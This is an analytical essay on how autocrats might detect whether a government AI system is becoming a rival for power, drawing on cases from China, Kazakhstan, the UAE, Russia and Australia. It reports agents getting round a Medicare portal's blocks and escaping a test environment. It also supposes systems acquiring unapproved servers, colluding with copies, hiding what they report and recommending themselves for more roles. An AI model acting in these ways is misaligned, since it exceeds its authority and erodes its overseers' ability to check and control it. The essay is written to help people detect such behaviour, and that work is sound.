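The developers limited the trial to 30 fairly poor and remote counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country's administrative area. One researcher said they wanted to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats, especially the most powerful ones. By the time Chen wrote about the system in February 2019, several local governments in Hunan province had switched it off. An inspector in Ningxiang, where it was still running, said his agency was under enormous pressure. The researchers had little or no hope left of extending it nationwide.

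Here the system was restricted, while many of the people it had caught were punished lightly. There is no sign that Xi Jinping or anyone near him ordered the restrictions. Local officials could turn the system off without persuading him that it was dangerous. Some objected that no law or regulation gave a computer the right to search sensitive databases, but none accused it of seeking power.

China's leaders remained interested in using AI against corruption. In January 2025 Xi called for more tools to fight it, and the party's discipline commission stressed the use of big data. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that guidelines on AI in public bidding followed. It also reports that inspectors in Zhejiang province detained an administrator named Feng Jiang after AI had flagged possible misconduct in several tenders. He had taken bribes to pay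 off the committees that reviewed the bids. A ruler who wants to catch people like Feng might count their dislike of the system in its favor.

### Courtiers as accusers

Zero Trust shows that officials can recognize an AI system as a threat to themselves long before a ruler sees it as a threat to his rule. They may denounce it, as competitors for trade concessions may have denounced Jang Song Thaek. Officials know their own ministries well, so a trade official might notice that the system kept sending contracts to one company, or that staff were following its instructions instead of the ruler's. The ruler would learn about this without having to know what a dangerous AI system looks like.

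The warning could be true whatever the accuser's motives. Drusus resented Sejanus as a competitor, but he was right that Sejanus was collecting soldiers and statues. Even a corrupt official in Hunan could reasonably object that a computer was using powers no law had given it.

But a ruler has good reasons to discount warnings from people who would gain from the system's removal. Suppose that a ruler thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI system is a rival. If the system cuts into officials' income, they will complain in 90 percent of cases when it is a rival and in 80 percent of cases when it is harmless. After a complaint, the chance that it is a rival is:

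(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 11 percent

The complaint has told the ruler almost nothing. Now suppose that it comes from a minister whose career has benefited from the system. Such ministers might complain about 20 percent of rivals and only 2 percent of harmless systems. The chance is then:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 53 percent

The figures are invented, but they show why a ruler should pay more attention to an accuser who has something to lose by speaking. Such accusers are rare. In the example, four out of five ministers with something to lose say nothing even when the system is a rival.

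A ruler might also dismiss the complaints for worse reasons. Many rulers would buy an AI system to weaken officials who steal or disobey, so they would see the officials' anger as proof that it was working. Taking the complaints seriously would also mean admitting a mistake, which few people at court would want to point out.

The way the UAE has set up its project discourages complaints. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt AI agents. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* adds that each minister must lead the team that introduces them. The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs also give prizes for the three best agents.

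This is a sensible way to stop ministries from quietly switching off a useful system, as the counties in Hunan did. But a minister who warned that the agents were becoming too powerful would sound as if they had fallen behind schedule, and would also be criticizing their own work. The ruler is therefore unlikely to hear such a warning, even though it would deserve to be taken seriously.

A ruler could partly avoid the problem by ignoring the accuser's motives and asking for evidence that can be checked, such as a report that the system had left out of its summary. A corrupt official can provide such evidence as easily as an honest one, but could also forge it. Zero Trust's researchers expected some officials to falsify data and relied on the system to catch them by comparing different records. A ruler who used the accused system to check the accuser's evidence would have to trust the system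 they were investigating.

### Has any government seen a contender for power?

A Kazakh regulator came closest to barring an AI system from office. In January 2026, TASS reported that the country's financial markets agency had found SKAI's appointment to a company's board illegal because only a natural person may serve on one. The regulator said that an independent director needs professional judgment and must bear personal responsibility. An association of minority shareholders had requested the ruling and had also written to the prosecutor general.

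But the regulator was worried about accountability and did not suggest that SKAI might take over the fund. The ruling also had little visible effect, since Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page still listed SKAI in August 2026.

No autocratic government is publicly known to have restricted a particular AI system because it feared that the system would take power for itself. China's general warnings about losing control of AI come closer to expressing that fear than anything a government has done to a system it uses. When a system causes trouble, governments usually correct its output or look for a person to hold responsible. In 2022, officials in Henan province turned bank depositors' COVID-19 health codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest. The authorities later disciplined several officials, which was reasonable because the software had done what those officials wanted.

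The treatment of chatbots and foreign models best fits the view that rulers would suspect the people behind AI, while the treatment of systems inside government better fits the view that AI would go unwatched. Those government systems do face some checks on their data and legal authority. Neither pattern is strong evidence of how a ruler would treat a more powerful system. SKAI had voted with the majority on practically everything, and the UAE's first agents mostly helped with paperwork. A ruler quick to suspect rivals could have looked closely at all of these systems and correctly decided that none could yet take over.

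## Signs that could lead a ruler to treat an AI system as a rival

A ruler might judge a more powerful system differently if someone noticed a warning sign and reported it. Nobody has counted how much more often any sign appears in AI systems that are rivals than in harmless ones, so any estimate depends on reasoning about what else could cause the sign. The AI incidents of 2026 help a little by showing what gets discovered and how long discovery takes.

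Rulers would probably look first for the signs they know from human rivals: an independent power base, popularity, family ties and contact with foreigners. Each has some equivalent in software.

### Money, computing power and dependence

An AI system's power base would be money in accounts it controls, computing power that nobody assigned to it, and offices that can't run without it.

Spending and computer use leave records that could show an AI system acquiring resources it doesn't need for its work. An auditor might find that an AI agent that buys office supplies has also been paying for servers no ministry ordered, or a data center manager might report that some machines are running jobs with no known owner. Most such discoveries will have an innocent explanation. Officials order more capacity than they need and forget about it, and an agent might rent extra servers to finish a tax calculation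 on time. The auditor should find out who approved the spending and whether the agent gave up the servers once the work was done. If nobody approved it and the agent kept the servers, the ruler has some of the best available evidence of a rival, because a harmless system would seldom need to keep resources outside its work.

A ruler can measure how much the government depends on an AI system by switching it off for a day and seeing which offices stop working. The result might be frightening, but it would be weak evidence of what the system is likely to do, because governments buy these systems for offices to rely on, and offices would come to rely on a harmless system as much as a dangerous one. Dependence indicates how much damage the system could do if it were a rival, and rulers easily confuse that with how likely it is to be a rival.

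Dependence is also worth separating from other worries about AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) is a survey experiment in which 1,198 people each considered three issues: tax, welfare and bail. It has separate conditions for dependence on AI, people's ability to contest its decisions and their ability to assess them. A treasury that can't work without an AI system is in less danger if its staff can still examine and overrule the system's decisions.

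### Popularity

In some polls, more than half of respondents prefer AI to their current officials. In April and May 2026 the Russian job site SuperJob asked 1,600 economically active people whether AI should replace government officials, and 55 percent were in favor. 54 percent would give AI some of the seats in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. Supporters wrote that AI doesn't take bribes or get tired. Support was higher among people aged 45 and over (63 percent) than among those under 35 (50 percent). One opponent predicted that new officials with access to the settings would replace the old ones, which is close to Gunitsky and Schneier's argument about digital praetorians.

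The polling organization VCIOM surveyed 1,600 Russian adults that May and got a less favorable answer. According to www1.ru's *Love, Faith, and Power* (2026), 59 percent did not want algorithms to take part in governing the country, although 61 percent would trust them to detect financial crimes. The two polls could be consistent, because someone might want a machine to replace a corrupt clerk and still want a human to lead the country.

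These figures don't show that AI is more popular than Vladimir Putin. Meduza (2026) reports that 69 percent of Russians said they trusted him in late June, though this was the lowest figure since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Trust in the government had fallen much further, from 67 to 53 percent in a year. In the Center for the National Interest's *Who Russians Really Want in Charge*, Paul Saunders interprets the SuperJob result as a quiet protest vote against the political system. An older SuperJob poll supports that interpretation. According to ForkLog's *Over half of Russians back replacing deputies with artificial intelligence* (2021), it found majority support for replacing Duma deputies with AI more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few Russians can have had much experience of capable AI.

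In China, 87 percent of people trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States, according to Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). Edelman asked people in four other countries, but not in China, whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI. The survey therefore can't compare trust in AI with trust in leaders in China, which is the comparison that would most interest Xi Jinping. Since the Chinese state promotes AI, some people may also have expressed trust in it out of caution.

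A widely repeated international figure is hard to interpret because two sources describe it differently. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, states that 58 percent trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* describes the same 58 percent as the share who trust their chatbot to act in their interests, against 28 percent for elected officials. The two claims differ because someone can trust a chatbot to act in their interests and still trust their representative more. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that, over three rounds of questions in 2025, slightly more people each time agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives.

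People who tell a pollster they would accept rule by AI may not vote for it. A Rasmussen poll found that 41 percent of likely American voters aged 18 to 39 would let an advanced AI control most public policy decisions, according to The Washington Times (2025). But AI candidates in real elections, including one called Alisa in Russia, attracted more media attention than votes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, where support for an "AI mayor" fell in later elections.

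A ruler would have more reason to worry if one AI system became popular than if people liked AI in general. Citizens might send that system their petitions instead of writing to the palace, or complain loudly when it went offline. Personal AI agents could make such a following very large. Half of respondents to VCIOM's May survey said they used AI every day. If one model also filled in their forms and did their shopping, it would deal privately with millions of people, whereas a popular general mostly addresses crowds. The interior ministry would probably notice such a following and report it quickly.

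The most likely explanation for an AI system's popularity would be that its service was good. A harmless system would be as popular as a dangerous one that was equally helpful, so popularity is poor evidence of danger.

UNITED24 Media's *Most Russians Want AI to Replace Corrupt Government Officials, Poll Finds*, a Ukrainian article that relays The Moscow Times, quotes the speaker of Russia's Duma, Vyacheslav Volodin, as objecting that AI "has no conscience". He warned his colleagues never to surrender decisions to neural networks, though they also stood to lose their seats. Natalya Komarova, a regional governor, proposed replacing every official except the president with AI, and resigned soon afterwards. The timing doesn't prove that she lost her job because of the proposal.

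Saunders also reports that SuperJob's page about the poll disappeared and that its address now leads to a survey about April Fools' Day office pranks. A website fault might explain this. If censors removed the page, they may have cared less about AI's popularity than about what the poll implied about officials.

### Copies and related models

Rulers fear a subordinate's relatives partly because relatives help each other. An AI system's closest equivalents to relatives are its copies, which can number in the thousands, and any other models its developer built from the same original. A ruler might see these systems helping each other if those in three ministries all recommended the same obscure candidate for a post. Two ministers comparing their briefings could notice the pattern, as could a technician who reads the logs.

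Agreement between copies of an AI system is almost no evidence of coordination, because identical software with similar data will usually give similar answers. Messages between copies in different ministries would be stronger evidence if neither ministry's work required them. A system that repeatedly recommended against replacing related systems while judging unrelated ones strictly would also be a warning sign. Even then, the system might have learned from its training data to prefer a familiar style of work.

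A ruler should at least avoid treating reports from related AI systems as independent evidence. If five copies of one model report that a sixth is working properly, their reports together provide roughly as much evidence as one.

### Foreign owners and updates

Among the signs of a human rival, foreign contact would be the easiest to notice in an AI system, because the contract names the owner and technicians know where the servers are. Counterintelligence officers would readily report it. But foreign contact is so common among AI systems that it hardly distinguishes one from another. A VCIOM survey from December 2025, reported by TASS, found that ChatGPT was the most widely used AI among Russian internet users, at 38 percent, followed by Russia's GigaChat at 21 percent and China's DeepSeek at 20 percent.

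Acting on this sign also has drawbacks. UNITED24 Media reports that Russia's digital ministry has drafted a bill requiring developers to use only domestic data and hardware, and that large companies, including the state oil company Rosneft, have criticized it. Some industry leaders think AI cut off from the rest of the world can't work. Buyers elsewhere face a similar trade-off between loyalty and competence. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries believed China had overtaken the United States in AI capability, but that trust in Chinese AI was not correspondingly high.

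A change in behavior after an update from abroad is better evidence of a rival than foreign ownership is. Technicians could ask the system the same questions before and after every update and compare the answers. If the system began to favor one country's companies, they could show the ruler the specific answers that had changed. Updates also change answers for innocent reasons, so the technicians would need to find out whether the supplier had announced the change and whether the new answers consistently helped anyone in particular.

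### Reports that nobody else can check

Some warning signs have no close human equivalent, or are much stronger in an AI system. One is that nobody can independently check what the system reports. A human gatekeeper rarely controls every channel, and even Tiberius could bypass Sejanus by sending orders through Macro. An AI system that collects the statistics, summarizes the police reports and sorts the mail could leave a ruler with no second source.

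The ruler would see nothing unusual, since the AI system's summaries would still arrive on time. To discover that the government had lost independent ways to check them, someone would have to take ten recent claims and ask who could confirm each one without using the system. A statistician whose survey the government had canceled, or an ambassador who kept hearing a different story abroad, might warn the ruler.

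A government may close offices that could check the AI system simply to save money, because they seem to duplicate the system's work. Almost any government that automates will close some, so the lack of a check is no evidence of what the system will do. But it makes every other sign less useful, because the ruler can't tell whether a month without reports means that nothing happened or that nobody passed on the news.

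### Refusals and unrequested actions

Refusals are easy to notice. If an AI system declined to draw up a list of journalists to arrest, the official who gave the order would probably tell the ruler the same day. People find robots more threatening when they believe the robots can disregard commands, and a ruler who regards a minister's refusal as treason might react much more strongly.

Developers deliberately train many models to refuse certain requests, and a system may also refuse because two of its instructions conflict, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the system is a rival. If the refusal is open, the ruler at least knows about it and can respond. The ruler should be more concerned if the refusals protect the system's own position, for example if the system does every other task but won't hand its work over to a replacement.

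Unrequested actions are harder to notice, as the Australian government discovered. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around the portal's blocks (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

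OpenAI says its models were looking for answers and took actions the company had not intended. That is plausible, and nothing published about the case suggests that the agent was trying to gain power. OpenAI also found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or set up lasting access to the server. Lasting access would have been a much worse sign, because the agent didn't need it to answer a question about medical spending. Still, an agent that works around a block to finish a report might also work around a ruler's limits.

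The delay is the most useful part of the case for anyone trying to notice such actions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, using documents presented to parliament:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of billions of past runs. |
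| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, using an inbox for tips from the public. |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach. |

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and only the last nine were due to slow communication inside the government. The government's own systems had missed the breach, and it learned of it only because a foreign company checked its records and admitted what it had found. Albanese ordered an investigation into why the systems had missed it.

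An autocrat might wait longer for such news, because a supplier that expects prison or expropriation has less reason to confess, and an official who passes it on also reveals that the ministry's defenses failed. Australia's timeline became public because a senator asked for the documents, and few autocrats have to answer such requests.

The Medicare breach was one of several such incidents. In July, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company disclosed six more cases of misaligned behavior in September, the week before Albanese spoke. Jose and Thomas report that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents gained access to outside systems. So unrequested actions do become public, but often through the developer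 and sometimes months later.

### Advice that enlarges the adviser's role

An AI system that advises on how to organize the government will sometimes recommend itself for more of the work. It might suggest that it could review contracts faster than the current committee, and later that the ruler no longer needs a separate economic adviser. Each recommendation could be sensible, but a ruler should worry if the system's role keeps growing and the number of other advisers keeps shrinking, whatever questions the ruler asks.

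The advisers displaced by the system would be the first to complain, but the ruler could discount their complaints as self-interested. A clerk with no stake in the matter could provide better evidence by keeping a tally. Whenever the system advised on a job that either it or a person could do, the clerk would record whether it recommended itself or the person.

Suppose a harmless system would choose itself in half of these cases and a rival in 70 percent. If the system has chosen itself in 7 cases out of 10, the likelihood ratio is:

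(0.7 / 0.5)^7 × (0.3 / 0.5)^3 ≈ 2.3

A ruler who initially saw a 1 percent chance that the system was a rival should now put it at about 2 percent. If the system has chosen itself in 70 cases out of 100, however, the chance rises to about 97 percent. The pattern is therefore very weak evidence over a month but could be very strong evidence over several years.

That result depends heavily on how often a harmless system would choose itself. If software is better at most of these jobs, a harmless system might also choose itself 70 percent of the time, and the tally would be worthless as evidence. For a fairer standard, the clerk could ask a system from an unrelated developer whether the first system should do the work in the same cases. The ruler could also check whether the system sometimes recommends giving a task back to people when that is the better choice, which would provide at least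 some reassurance.

### Adding signs together

No single sign is likely to settle the matter, so a ruler has to combine several. Suppose there are 10,000 AI systems, of which 100 are rivals. The ruler therefore starts with a 1 percent chance that any one of them is a rival. A certain sign appears in 50 percent of the rivals and 10 percent of the harmless systems, which makes it five times likelier in a rival. The chance that a system showing this sign is a rival is:

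50 / (50 + 990) ≈ 5 percent

Now suppose there are two more signs, each equally informative and independent of the others. Independent here means that, among harmless systems, one sign doesn't make another more likely, and the same is true among rivals. Two signs raise the chance to 20 percent. All three appear in 12.5 rivals and 9.9 harmless systems on average, so the chance becomes:

12.5 / (12.5 + 9.9) ≈ 56 percent

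At 5 percent, a ruler has good reason to order tests on a copy of the system, but perhaps not to shut down the tax office. Leaving the system in charge of anything important would be reckless at 56 percent.

Three signs count for much less if they have a common cause. Suppose the signs are new servers, new offices that depend on the system, and the departure of human advisers. A ruler's order to expand the system quickly would produce all three. If such an order applies to just one system in every 100, whether rival or harmless, about 13 rivals and 109 harmless systems will show all three signs:

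13 / (13 + 109) ≈ 11 percent

The possibility of an expansion order barely changes how strong each sign is as evidence on its own, since one sign still raises the chance to between 4 and 5 percent. But it makes the signs much weaker evidence in combination, so a ruler should ask whether one event could explain them all before adding them together. If the ruler learns from the archives that nobody ordered an expansion, the chance goes back up to 56 percent. If somebody did, it falls to 1 percent, because the order would have produced the signs in any system.

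Reports of unrelated incidents can have a common cause. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it had started partly because of the Hugging Face incident. A ruler who heard about both within a few months might conclude that AI agents had suddenly become much more dangerous, when the reports came close together partly because OpenAI had started looking. Likewise, three ministers who denounce a system in the same week may all have heard the story from one angry official.

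### Alarming signs and good evidence

The signs most likely to alarm a ruler are often poor evidence that an AI system is a rival. The table ranks the signs from strongest to weakest evidence. The ranking is a judgment, since no government has published the data needed to test it.

| Sign | How much it would alarm a ruler | How good it is as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money or computing power that nobody approved | A good deal, if an auditor finds it | Strong, especially if the system keeps it after the task is finished |
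| Advice that keeps enlarging the system's role | Little, because it looks like efficiency | Strong over many cases, if another system provides a standard of comparison |
| Unrequested actions | A good deal, if they become public | Moderate, and strong if they gain the system lasting access |
| Coordination between copies | Little, unless the ruler thinks of them as a group | Moderate for messages their work doesn't need, very weak for mere agreement |
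| Foreign owners, servers or updates | Very much | Weak, unless behavior changes after an update for no good reason |
| Refusal of an order | Very much | Weak, unless the refusals protect the system's own position |
| Popularity | Very much, if people compare the system with the ruler | Very weak |
| Offices that can't run without it | Little until it breaks down | Very weak, but it shows how much damage is possible |
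| No independent check on its reports | Little | None by itself, but it makes the other signs unreliable |

Refusals, foreign ties and popularity alarm rulers because they resemble disloyalty in people. The best evidence that an AI system is a rival is in routine records, such as a long tally of its recommendations or an unexplained bill for servers. These records may never reach a ruler who employs spies to watch ministers but leaves the accounts to the software. Such a ruler could easily scrap a system that had refused to draft an unlawful arrest warrant and keep one that had recommended itself for every vacant post.
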